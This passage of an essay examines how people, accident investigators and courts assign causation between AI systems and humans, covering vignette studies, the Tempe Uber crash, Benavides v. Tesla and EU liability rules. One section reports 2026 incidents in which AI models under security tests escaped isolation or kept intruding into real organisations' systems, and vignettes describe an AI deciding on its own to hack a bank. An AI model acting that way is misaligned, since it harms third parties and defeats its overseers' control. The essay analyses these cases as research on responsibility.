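One explanation is that norms affect which alternatives people think about. If Kate should have oiled the machine, people naturally consider what would have happened if she had. If she was supposed to leave it alone, that possibility seems irrelevant, so people are less likely to notice that the breakdown depended on her.

A rival explanation is that participants are really judging blame. The psychologist Mark Alicke holds that people who want to blame someone exaggerate that person's causal role, so those who blame Kate describe her failure as the cause. Justin Sytsma and Jonathan Livengood also connect the effect with responsibility but don't think it involves a bias. They hold that the ordinary word "cause" is close in meaning to "is responsible for", so people who single out the professor are answering the question correctly as they understand it.

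Henne's dissertation contains experiments that bear on this dispute. Participants looked at pictures of a machine whose speaker can play music when a blue wire is *not* touching a battery. A safety switch determined whether the wire was supposed to touch the battery. Participants then chose "causes" or "allows" to complete a sentence relating the wire's not touching the battery to the music.

In the first experiment, some of the 852 participants saw only one picture, in which the wire wasn't touching the battery and the music played. They chose "causes" more often if the wire was supposed to be touching the battery. The same was true of participants who also saw that the music stopped when the wire touched the battery. But a third group also saw that the speaker could be silent with the wire away from the battery, and in this group it made no detectable difference whether the wire was supposed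 to be touching.

The second experiment, with 557 people, also told participants which combination of wire and music was physically impossible. Their answers then depended on whether the remaining possibilities fitted causing or merely allowing, and the norm made no detectable difference in either case. Henne reports a similar result with a football video game in which a goalkeeper doesn't lunge for a shot.

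This is what we'd expect if norms affect causal judgements by bringing alternatives to mind, because norms should then matter less once someone has laid the alternatives out. The norm also affected judgements about a wire in the first experiment, and it's hard to see why anyone would want to blame a wire. A defender of Sytsma and Livengood could reply that we hold things responsible in a thin sense, as when we say that a faulty wire was responsible for a fire. The norm effects in the first experiment were also small, so the later experiments may have missed an effect that was still there.

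If the first explanation is right, an investigator could reduce the influence of norms by showing people a table of what would have happened under each alternative, like the four possible nights in the dosing case. If the second is right, the table wouldn't help much, and it would be better to ask about causation and blame separately, as in most of the studies of AI.

### The hacked bank accounts

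The bank-hacking story comes from a set of five online studies that Carro and Lagnado ran with participants from the UK and the US. In Study 1, 50 people read that a user had asked an AI system to "generate money quickly" and that the system had decided by itself to hack a bank, which cost the bank and its clients millions of dollars. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the AI at 80.4 and the user at 42.2 for causing the losses. The blame ratings were similar, at 78.4 for the AI and 45 for the user.

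Several things could explain that gap. The AI was closer to the losses, and only the AI broke the law and intended to break into the accounts. When participants explained their answers, 26% of the responses mentioned intention or foresight, 20% autonomy and 18% the violation of a norm.

Study 2 varied how much the AI decided for itself, with about 160 people divided between the version described earlier, in which the user orders the hacking, and two others:

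| Version | AI caused the losses | User caused the losses |
|---|---|---|
| User tells the AI to hack the bank | 62 | 82 |
| User asks for money, AI decides to hack the bank | 80 | 51 |
| AI decides both to get money and to hack the bank | 78 | 48 |

In the first version, participants now rated the user higher even though the AI was still closer to the losses and both had broken the law, so closeness can't be the whole explanation. Carro and Lagnado contrast this with an earlier experiment in which one human told another to do something harmful, and participants generally saw the person who did it as the cause. They suggest that people think a human can refuse an order but see an AI system as more like a tool. Once the AI had chosen its own method, also letting it choose its goal made no significant difference.

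Study 3 swapped the roles. In one version an AI tells Brown to hack the bank and he does. In the other it tells him only to generate money, and he decides to hack the bank. Combining these ratings with those from Study 2 shows how people judge a human and an AI in the same role:

| Role | Human in this role | AI in this role |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the hacking | 82.0 | 56.3 |
| Hacks the bank on orders | 84.4 | 62.2 |
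| Asks only for money | 50.9 | 27.4 |
| Decides to hack the bank | 92.7 | 79.5 |

Participants rated the human 13 to 26 points higher than the AI in every role. When one party ordered the hacking and the other carried it out, participants rated the human higher in either role. The human and AI figures in each row come from different studies, so participants weren't randomly assigned between them, and people may have found a story in which an AI orders a man to rob a bank strange. But the differences are large and all in the same direction.

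### Adding a developer

In Study 4, 159 people read stories that also described the AI's developer. In the first version, Brown orders the hacking, and the developer had released the AI even though tests showed that it could plan attacks on banks. In the second, Brown asks only for money, and the developer had not tested the AI properly. Brown also goes out to buy groceries, although the developer expects users to supervise the AI continuously. Participants rated how far each party caused the losses, and how likely the losses would have been without that party:

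| | Hacking ordered: cause | Hacking ordered: likely without them | AI decides: cause | AI decides: likely without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 85.7 | 58.8 | 38.1 | 57.4 |
| AI | 54.3 | 23.8 | 73.3 | 18.7 |
| Developer | 77.9 | 28.7 | 81.8 | 27.5 |

The but-for test can't explain the result of the first version. Participants thought the losses would have been fairly likely without the user and unlikely without the AI, but they rated the user as much more of a cause. They may have thought that someone else would soon have given such a dangerous AI the same order. If so, Brown's order resembles the first overdose order in the standby case, where there is causation without dependence. That would explain why people call him a cause at all, but not why they rate him so far above the AI.

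In the second version, the developer fails to test the AI properly and the user fails to supervise it. Neither omission can be cleanly compared with an act, because the AI's autonomy also differs between the versions. But participants rated the developer about the same for not testing the AI properly as for knowingly releasing a dangerous one, so they showed no sign of treating the omission as a lesser cause.

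Leaving the AI unsupervised doesn't seem to have added much to the user's rating, which was 38.1, compared with 50.9 in Study 2, where he made the same request and the story didn't say whether he supervised the AI. Carro and Lagnado attribute the drop to the developer's presence, which lowered the user's rating without significantly changing the AI's. The rating might have fallen further if Brown had stayed at his desk, but no version of the story tests this. None of the five studies keeps the rest of the story the same while comparing a person who fails to stop the AI with one who does something harmful.

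Study 5 changed only how much the story revealed about the AI. It divided the system into a language model, which planned the hacking, and a tool that carried it out. When the AI chose to hack the bank, participants rated the tool at 78.4 and the language model at 68.7. The user's rating fell to 25.0, half of what it was when the story described a single AI system, even though his actions were the same. Naming another component in the story seems to change people's judgments much as adding a variable can change the verdict of a causal model.

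### Failing to take the wheel

More direct evidence about omissions comes from stories about cars with two drivers. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) describes cars in which a main driver steers and a second driver is supposed to correct the main driver's mistakes. Either driver could be a human or a machine. In a "missed intervention", the main driver stays on a course that will kill a pedestrian and the second driver doesn't swerve. This case has the same equation as the dosing case, with the main driver in place of the AI system and the second driver in place of the monitor. In a "bad intervention", the main driver is on a safe course and the second driver swerves into a pedestrian.

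Participants rated how far each driver caused the death and how much blame each deserved. The two questions produced no significant difference, so the researchers combined the answers. (In some versions the question was about the car company rather than the car, and they combined those ratings as well.) Their second study included cars with only one driver, which makes it possible to compare acts with omissions:

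| Driver | Swerves into the pedestrian | Doesn't swerve away |
|---|---|---|
| Human, driving alone | 84.5 | 75.7 |
| Machine, driving alone | 80.6 | 75.6 |
| Human, watching over a machine | 83.1 | 70.2 |
| Machine, watching over a human | 78.2 | 48.5 |

When a driver was alone, people judged not swerving away to be nearly as bad as swerving into someone. Ratings were lower for the omission than for the act, by 9 points for the human driver and 5 for the machine. This fits a common finding that people see omissions as somewhat less causal than acts with the same result. Henne suggests this is because the alternatives to an act and to an omission differ in how normal they seem.

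In the last row, the machine's rating falls by 30 points. The machine failed to act both here and when it drove alone, so that can't be the main reason for the drop. The difference is that here a human had also made a mistake. The machine's role in the car doesn't explain the drop either. When the machine was the main driver and a human failed to correct it, participants rated the machine at 59.5, still well below its rating when it drove alone. Sharing the car with a machine that had also made a mistake lowered the human's rating much less.

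The first study, with 786 participants in the United States, included cars with two human drivers or two machine drivers. When both missed the pedestrian, the ratings were:

| Main driver and second driver | Main driver | Second driver |
|---|---|---|
| Human and human | 73.5 | 74.0 |
| Human and machine | 77.7 | 53.5 |
| Machine and human | 57.2 | 72.7 |
| Machine and machine | 67.5 | 68.5 |

The second driver had the last chance to save the pedestrian, but this made little difference to people's ratings when both drivers were of the same kind. If people judge the dosing case the same way, they should rate the AI system and the monitoring program about equally when both fail. If a human operator replaces the monitoring program, they should rate the operator well above the AI system, even though the equation is the same. The NHS representative similarly emphasized the human's role by describing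 the false record as human error.

The results don't explain why people judged the machine less harshly. When Awad and colleagues asked about competence, participants rated human and machine drivers about the same. Participants weren't generally lenient towards machines either, since they rated a machine and a human alike in a bad intervention, where only the second driver erred. The gap also disappeared in a third study, where the drivers had to choose between killing one pedestrian and killing five. Because the rating combined blame with causation, we also can't tell from the machine's lower rating whether people thought it had caused less of the harm.

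Participants also gave some responsibility to parties who could do nothing during the drive. The passenger in a fully autonomous car that failed to swerve received an average rating of 33, and the maker or make of an ordinary car whose human driver failed to swerve received 36. In any correct equation for these cars, the death does not depend on what the passenger did during the drive. Participants may have been thinking about earlier choices, such as getting into the car or building it without a better safety system.

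Awad and colleagues conclude that the public may react too weakly when a machine and a human both fail, and that juries could therefore put too little pressure on manufacturers. But the data are from 2017, when few people had ridden in a self-driving car, so attitudes may have changed.

### Robots that don't act

People can judge a machine's failure to act more harshly than a human's. In an experiment by Bertram Malle and colleagues (2015), a human or a robot could divert a runaway train towards one worker to save four others. According to Carro and Lagnado's summary, participants blamed the robot more than the human for not diverting the train.

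This seems to conflict with the third car study, which found no difference between human and machine drivers. But Malle's robot was the only one that could act, while two of the drivers in the car stories shared control. People may also sympathise easily with a human who can't bring himself to kill one person to save four, but expect a robot to choose the fewest deaths. If so, the robot's inaction departs further from its default than the human's does, though this is only a guess.

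How responsible people hold a monitor, such as a warning system, can depend on whether it succeeds or fails. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, asked 746 people about a driver with an AI assistant that could warn of danger by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. Participants rated responsibility from −100 to 100. When the assistant was active and the car crashed, they rated the assistant 68 points below the driver. When the car didn't crash, they rated the two about equally, and the assistant's rating was 86 points higher than after a crash.

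People give an AI monitor substantial credit when it succeeds, which is hard to reconcile with any ranking that treats success as the monitor's default. But the credit depends on the outcome, because if the assistant gave a proper warning before the crash, it did its job in that case too.

When the assistant was inactive and the car crashed, participants rated it 143 points below the driver. This result doesn't show how people judge a monitor that should have sent a warning and didn't, because an assistant can be inactive without having failed. A second study, with 194 people, replaced the AI with an ordinary warning device. Participants held the device much less responsible than the driver whether or not it was active. Calling the device an "AI" was apparently enough for participants to give it a share of the responsibility, although those in the first study mostly agreed that the AI was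 just a tool.

### When it matters that one party is an AI

Other recent studies found little difference between humans and machines. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies with 628 people, using stories about driving, medicine and military decisions in which a human and a machine each acted autonomously. Participants blamed whichever one had violated a norm, whether human or machine. In the third study, more blame for one party went with less for the other, again regardless of which was the machine.

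In *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents*, Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado (2025) asked 298 people about a patient who harms herself a few hours after talking to an AI therapist or to a human on a helpline. The therapist either helps her calm down, follows a script without responding to what she says, or shows no care. Participants judged the AI and the human about equally causal and equally blameworthy in all three versions, though they thought the human was better able to foresee the harm when the therapist followed the script or showed no care.

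The difference appeared in how participants judged the therapist's trainer or developer. When the human therapist followed the script or showed no care, participants thought he was more of a cause than the person who trained him. They made no such distinction between the AI therapist and its developer in any version. This fits the bank story, where participants rated the developer about as highly as the AI that had decided to commit the crime.

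By contrast, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found that working with an AI increases the responsibility people assign to the human. In their stories, a human and a teammate, who is either an AI or another human, process bank loans together. Something goes wrong, such as discrimination against applicants, with no indication of who made the mistake. Across four studies with about 1,800 people, participants held the human 7 to 14 points more responsible when the teammate was an AI.

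Participants did so even when they had to imagine being that human, which is surprising because people usually avoid responsibility readily. The effect also appeared for a harmless filing error. Perceived autonomy seemed to explain it, since participants saw the AI as less free to decide, but their views about whether the AI had a mind did not. The studies were not preregistered, and they measured responsibility rather than causation.

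Some of the conflict between these results probably comes from differences in the stories. When only one party has done something wrong, people mostly name that party as the cause, as in the bad interventions and the stories of Meier and colleagues. When both have done something wrong, or nobody knows who did, people often assign the larger share of causation to the human. They may see a machine as the cause when only the machine made a mistake, but not when they can compare its mistake with a human's.

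The man who decides to hack the bank is an exception. He is the only one in the story who breaks the law, yet participants rated him 13 points higher than an AI that made the same decision. Intention may be the reason. Unlike anyone in the car or therapy stories, a bank robber means harm, and people may doubt that an AI can intend a crime in the same way. This would also explain why participants rated the human higher than the AI in both roles when one party orders the crime and the other commits it.

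Autonomy probably also affects how people assign causation. Meier and colleagues described machines that act independently, and people judged them like humans. Nyilasy and colleagues described an AI working in a team with a human, and people saw it as constrained. Only Carro and Lagnado varied autonomy within a single story, and their participants shifted causation from the user to the AI as soon as it chose its own methods. People might therefore assign more causation to a monitor that blocks orders by itself than to one that only advises an operator, even if both miss the same overdose.

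Whether people blame the AI system or the human more also depends on the field, or at least on the scenario chosen within it. Carro and Lagnado cite two studies of autonomous vehicles in which people blamed the systems more than the humans, the opposite of the result for missed interventions. Qiao and colleagues cite another study in which people blamed humans more than AI systems for plane crashes.

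The wording of a story can also make a difference. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025) reports an experiment with 122 students, who read about an AI, Dr. A.I., that gave dangerous medical advice. In one version the AI "made an error when it recommended" a harmful cure, and in the other it generated the recommendation but was described as something the company had designed. The first wording led students with little experience of AI, but not those with more, to hold it more responsible. Across all students, the average rating for the AI was almost the same under both wordings, 49.9 and 49.1, so this is weak evidence that wording matters much in general. But the bank story says the AI "took the initiative", and some of its high ratings may come from phrases like that.

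### Language models as judges

Engineers already use language models to find the agent responsible for a failure, so it would be useful to know whether these models assign causation the way people do. *MoCa* (Allen Nie and colleagues, 2023) compared the two using stories from earlier experiments on causal and moral judgement. Newer models' answers matched people's more often than older models' did, but the newer models still weighted factors such as whether someone had broken a norm quite differently from people. A model's answers can therefore match people's on most stories but differ on those that isolate a particular factor.

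The models in that comparison are now several generations old, and current ones may weigh these factors differently. The stories about cars with two drivers would make a good test. An engineer could give a model four versions of the same missed intervention, changing only which drivers are human, and check whether the model rates the machine driver lower when the other driver is human. If it does, agreement with people would be a poor reason to trust the model's judgment of an accident, because both would be rating the machine lower for the same unexplained reason.

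## How investigators and courts choose between acts and omissions

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated system was driving, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to take over if it made a mistake. Awad and colleagues' stories included missed interventions like this one, with a machine as the main driver and a human as the second, and their participants rated the human higher than the machine. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, also named the human first in its account of the cause.

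### The Tempe crash

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. It classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the label, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't predict that she would walk into the car's path.

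With 1.2 seconds left, the system determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it to delay braking for one second when this happened, so that false alarms would not cause violent braking. Uber expected the operator to respond to the hazard. If, after that second, braking within the system's limits could no longer prevent the crash, the system only slowed the car gradually and sounded an alert. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

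The NTSB named one probable cause and several contributing factors. Its 19 findings also criticise some things that the statement of cause doesn't mention:

| Factor | Act or omission | Place in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Operator doesn't watch the road | omission | probable cause |
| Uber doesn't assess risks or oversee its operators adequately | omission | contributing factor |
| Uber does too little about operators relaxing their attention | omission | contributing factor |
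| Pedestrian crosses outside a crosswalk | act | contributing factor |
| Arizona doesn't oversee testing sufficiently | omission | contributing factor |
| Uber switches off the car's factory-fitted collision warning and braking | act | findings only |
| Uber goes from two operators per car to one | act | findings only |
| System doesn't recognise the pedestrian | omission | findings only |
| System doesn't brake hard | omission | findings only |

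Everything in the statement of cause is an omission except the pedestrian's crossing. The automated system drove the car into her, which is production in Hall's sense, but the statement doesn't list that as a cause.

The but-for test doesn't explain this ranking. The NTSB did check that the crash depended on the operator. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, about 243 feet away, and an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within the next 1.9 seconds. But Volvo's simulations suggested that the factory-fitted braking might also have prevented the crash or made it less severe. When a British research centre re-created the crash with a standard car and a dummy, the car avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. Switching that braking off may well have been a but-for cause too, yet it appears only in the findings.

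The system's failure to brake in the last 1.2 seconds is harder to assess. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 73 feet from the pedestrian when that period began. At the system's braking limit of 0.71 g, it would have needed about 88 feet to stop, which is too far. Police calculated that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 68 feet, but only if the brakes reached full force instantly. Whether the car could have stopped in time therefore depends on how hard we assume it would have braked, and even at 0.92 g the margin is only about 5 feet.

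Harder braking might still have saved the woman's life by making the impact slower. But the NTSB states the probable cause of *the crash*, and a failure to soften an impact can't be a but-for cause of the impact itself. If the outcome variable had been her death, the NTSB would have had a stronger reason to include the system's failure to brake in its statement.

The choice of defaults explains more. The NTSB says that humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and it calls the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the loss of attention that occurs when a system rarely fails. Its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, pointed out that she had made the same trip successfully 73 times. If defaults were based on frequency, the default operator would be roughly as inattentive as she was. The NTSB seems instead to have judged her by her instructions, which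 were to watch the road, keep her hands near the wheel and not use her phone.

The NTSB judged the machine differently from the operator. According to its report, a system under development is expected to contain errors and failures, and the failure to recognise the pedestrian was a limitation that Uber should have managed. Uber's position resembles that of the hospital that connected an unreliable dosing system to its pumps. If failure is the system's default, the harm is attributed to the people who relied on it, which is why Uber's risk management is a contributing factor and the machine's error isn't. If the NTSB had also judged the operator by what usually happens, Uber's decision to rely on a single operator would have been the natural candidate for probable cause.

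The Tempe report fits poorly with the view that singling out causes identifies good targets for corrective action. The NTSB addressed two recommendations to the federal road safety regulator, two to Arizona, one to an association of state vehicle administrators and one to Uber. It addressed none to operators, although an operator's omission was the probable cause. Uber's own changes after the crash included bringing back the second operator, monitoring operators' attention in real time and leaving Volvo's collision systems on.

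The NTSB says it doesn't assign fault or blame, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil trials for damages. Even so, it seems to have assigned "probable cause" here to the person who most obviously broke a rule.

### Duty of care

Courts are more open about where their defaults come from. In a negligence claim, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable care to avoid harming certain people), breached it, and so caused the damage.

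When the claim is about an omission, the court considers only people who had a duty to act, which excludes the pharmacist on another ward. The duty also supplies the alternative for the but-for test. The court supposes the defendant did what reasonable care required and asks whether the harm would have happened anyway.

The English case *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1969) shows why both steps are needed. Three night watchmen came to a casualty department vomiting after drinking tea. The doctor on duty didn't examine them and sent word that they should go home and see their own doctors. One of them died of arsenic poisoning later that day. The judge held that the hospital had owed him a duty and breached it, but that he would have died even with proper care, so the hospital wasn't liable. In the notation of the dosing model, M = 0 was a deviant value, but setting M to 1 would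 have left D at 1.

This is close to what Audita does with its register of duties, except that the robots' operator writes the register before any accident, while a court usually decides what reasonable care required only after the harm. The court can therefore recognise a duty that nobody thought to write down, but the defendant may not have known the standard in advance.

In product liability law, a defect plays the role that a breach of duty plays in negligence law. A claimant can argue that a product lacked a safety feature it should have had, which treats the manufacturer's design as an omission. This was much of the argument in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

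### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that he hit a parked SUV while Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside it. Benavides Leon died. The car was using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that requires the driver to keep watching the road.

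Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo sued Tesla, mainly over things it hadn't done. They said the company hadn't stopped drivers from using Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, made sure that drivers were paying attention, or warned them adequately. According to Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, a case summary for law students, Tesla answered that McGee alone caused the collision and that the owner's manual and on-screen prompts gave enough warning.

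Judge Beth Bloom let the most important claims go to trial. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, one of her reasons was that a reasonable jury could find Autopilot defective because drivers could switch it on where it wasn't designed to work. WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, written by a law firm from the defence side, says Tesla's task at trial was to show that driver misuse, not a defect, caused the crash.

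The missing features could have prevented the crash only by changing what McGee did. Let L be 1 if the car has the features and W be 1 if the driver watches the road, and suppose the crash happens (D = 1) unless he does, so D = 1 − W. On Tesla's account, McGee was reckless and would have looked away in any case, so W is 0 whatever L is, and the crash doesn't depend on the design. On the plaintiffs' account, the design affected his attention. In the simplest version W = L, so setting L to 1 gives D = 1 − 1 = 0. McGee's inattention is a but-for cause on both accounts. The causal dispute is about the equation for W, and no experiment on the car alone could settle it, because the equation describes how the driver's attention depends on the design.

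In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that the judgment required Tesla to pay more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

If the crash depended on both McGee and Tesla, each has a degree of responsibility of 1, so the jury's percentages don't measure how much it depended on each. Because jurors have to divide 100% between the parties, they need another standard, such as how far each party fell short of what it should have done.

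Like the NTSB, the jury ranked the distracted human first and the company second. Awad and colleagues worried that such a ranking would put too little pressure on manufacturers. That didn't happen here, since the punitive damages were nearly five times the compensation, but this is only one verdict and it may be overturned.

Judge Bloom upheld the $243 million verdict in February 2026, and Tesla's appeal to the Eleventh Circuit is pending. Tesla argues that McGee's recklessness, not a defect, caused the collision (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The plaintiffs reply that the jury had enough evidence to find that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

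The appeal also concerns the default. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) describes a brief in which a coalition of business groups objects to any duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". A car without such features is normal if the default is what most manufacturers sell, but deviant if the default is what a reasonably safe design would include. The appeal court could therefore change whether Tesla's omission counts as a cause without revising any fact about the crash.

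### Companies explaining their own incidents

In July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that AI models had entered other organisations' computer systems during security tests. No court had ruled on the causes, so the first explanations came from the companies.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents found in a review of 141,006 test runs. The models were asked to break into a simulated system and told that they had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environment, the models did have access, and they reached the real systems of three organisations.

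OpenAI's models weren't given an open connection. In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company says that they circumvented controls meant to isolate them from the internet, then compromised parts of its own research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Set side by side, the two explanations are:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
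| What the models did | entered three organisations' systems through a connection left open by mistake | got out of an isolated environment and entered outside systems |
| What people didn't do | check the connections beforehand, monitor the tests as they ran, state which systems were off limits | apply the usual safeguards, recognise what earlier incidents meant |
| Main explanation | a badly configured test | misaligned models and inadequate safeguards |
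| Apparent default for a model | doing the task as described to it | staying within the intended limits of the task |

Anthropic calls its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that surrounds a model during a test, and an alignment failure is roughly a model doing things its developers didn't intend. Part of the contrast with OpenAI is factual, since using access that was left open differs from breaking through a barrier. But Anthropic's explanation also relies on the default in the last row, which fits some of the models' behaviour better than the rest.

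The three incidents involved different models. The oldest, Opus 4.7, recognised that it had reached real systems and carried on. Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet but reasoned its way back to believing that everything was simulated. The third, an internal research model, concluded that its target was real and stopped. Until a model had evidence that its target was real, the configuration error explains its actions well. Once Opus 4.7 had recognised a real target, the rest of the intrusion also depended on its not stopping. The witness in which it stops is plausible because another model did stop.

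Anthropic concedes part of this. It says that Mythos 5 went to lengths that fell short of ideal behaviour, and that three isolated incidents aren't a controlled comparison between models. It also says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". A company that sells models has an obvious interest in blaming the test rather than the model, although this diagnosis does blame Anthropic's own procedures.

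Outside descriptions named other causes. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, wrote that the models "broke out" of the test environment, which suggests an act of escape. An AI-generated entry in an incident database, the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), says that misconfigured tests made the models malfunction and that this malfunction "directly caused" the access. (The OECD warns that such entries aren't its official view.) "Malfunction" is an odd word for the early part of these runs, when the test environment, not the models, departed from its specification.

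Both companies ran the tests without the safeguards they use for public versions of their models. Anthropic says its safeguards would have blocked the behaviour, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that OpenAI's would have detected the incident as unsafe. If Anthropic is right, the absence of safeguards was a but-for cause of its incidents. It may also have been a but-for cause of OpenAI's. Anthropic treats the absence as a background condition, like oxygen in a fire, because it normally switches safeguards off to measure what a model can do. If testing with safeguards became the norm, their absence would look like a cause.

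OpenAI's omissions began earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that it missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. By OpenAI's account, an internal team saw some of this activity in late May, but its significance wasn't apparent to the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July. The tests resumed after that incident.

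As with the unsent alert, a fuller warning would have prevented the breach only if the leaders had acted on it, by keeping the tests closed or isolating them better.

OpenAI also asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent analysis. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, and their 91-page report focuses on how the agents collaborated. The observation in May, the response on 5 July and the alert that finally exposed the activity on 19 July all fall outside those dates. The date limit therefore restricted the variables in the analysis, keeping the models' main acts but leaving out most of the company's failures to notice them. OpenAI's own report does cover the earlier period, so those failures are on record.

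### Rules in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, defines a serious incident as any incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition does not require choosing between the system and the people around it as the cause.

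The word "indirectly" covers cases where a person fails to catch the system's mistake. If the false NHS record had led a doctor to give a seriously harmful treatment, the summary tool's error would have indirectly led to the harm, even though a human saved the wrong version. A monitor that malfunctions by failing to raise an alert can also meet the definition. The definition can be this broad because its main use is to decide what providers must report to the authorities. Under the Act's reporting rule for high-risk systems, a reasonable likelihood of a causal link is enough to require a report.

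Compensation requires a stricter test. The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Its default is the level of safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

The Directive explicitly covers one omission by manufacturers, the failure to supply software updates needed to keep a product safe. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product on the market. It can't use this defence if the defect comes from a lack of such updates and supplying them was within its control. Suppose the dosing monitor was safe when the hospital bought it, but a new type of order later made its alarm threshold too high. If the vendor could have sent an update and didn't, it couldn't rely on the monitor's condition at the time of sale. According to the Directive's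 preamble, the manufacturer shouldn't be liable if it supplies an update and the owner fails to install it.

The Directive also makes proof easier for claimants, even where full proof wouldn't be excessively difficult. A court must presume the causal link if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect, though the manufacturer may rebut the presumption. In the dosing case, the vendor would have to show that the patient would have been injured even if the monitor had worked, for instance because the operator had muted her alerts. Whether that would clear the vendor depends on how the national court understands causation, which the Directive doesn't define.

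A third party's act or omission doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim, even if it contributed to the damage, though the victim's own fault may. If a crash like the one in Key Largo happened under these rules and the court found the car defective, the driver's share of the fault wouldn't reduce what the manufacturer owed to a bystander. The manufacturer could seek a contribution from the driver under national law. The court might then have to compare the act with the omission, but only to divide the compensation between the manufacturer and the driver.

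The Directive covers manufacturers and certain other businesses in the supply chain, but not a hospital that merely uses a monitor badly. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts presume a link between a defendant's fault and either an AI system's output or "the failure of the AI system to produce an output". The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 after member states and the Parliament failed to agree on it.

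The proposal would have treated a system's silence like any other output. Suppose a hospital employee carelessly set the monitor's threshold too high and the monitor missed the overdose. If the carelessness was reasonably likely to have influenced the monitor, the court could have presumed that the carelessness caused the silence. The patient would still have had to prove that the silence led to the injury. Without the proposal, a patient who sues the hospital has to establish both links under national law, with whatever help its rules of evidence give. That may be especially hard when the monitor was silent, because it may leave no record of why.

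## Whether the answers are objective

If an appeal court can change whether Tesla's omission caused a crash without revising any fact about the crash, either causation isn't purely a matter of fact or the court is deciding something other than causation. Which is right depends partly on whether choices enter a causal model through its equations, its variables or its defaults.

Halpern and Hitchcock treat the equations as objective once a modeller has chosen the variables, but the modeller has much more freedom in choosing those variables. A traffic engineer might attribute a serious traffic accident to the design of the road, an educator to poor driving lessons, a sociologist to the pub where the driver got drunk, and a psychologist to the driver's recent break-up. Halpern and Hitchcock find all four answers reasonable, and a modeller can get each of them by choosing suitable variables.

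They conclude that judgements of actual causation are partly subjective, whereas the prevailing view in philosophy treats causation as objective, like the structure of a molecule that a chemist studies. They still think that the choice of a model needs justification. For example, a lawyer who argues that faulty brakes caused an accident has to justify her model, and her opponent needs to know which objections to it are legitimate.

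### Five worries about normality

Defaults make the answers depend on what people consider normal. Halpern and Hitchcock address the worries that this makes actual causation subjective, socially constructed, value-laden, context-dependent and vague. These worries are separate, and one can apply to a default even if the others don't.

The hospital's rule that operators must check every alert is socially constructed, since the hospital wrote it and could repeal it. But it isn't subjective, because an operator who thinks there is no such rule is wrong. The monitor's success rate can be measured, but a default based on it is vague, because there is no exact rate at which a miss becomes normal. A default based on a moral duty to protect patients is value-laden, and whether it is also subjective depends on whether moral claims can be true or false. The answers about the traffic accident vary with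 context even in models without defaults, so removing defaults wouldn't stop them from varying.

Halpern and Hitchcock's main reply is that norms and context don't affect the equations, because their "conceptual division of labour" leaves those to the normality ordering alone. Actual causation is also only one part of causation, so it can be partly subjective without making the effects of drugs or brakes a matter of opinion. Their grading of causes helps a little with vagueness, since a doubtful cause can rank below a clear one. But their rule about witnesses still draws a line between causes and non-causes.

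The reply works better for engineers than for courts. An engineer deciding how to wire the next pump needs only the equations, but the patient's lawyer has to show what caused this injury, and on Halpern and Hitchcock's account, that depends on the defaults.

### Counting every cause equally

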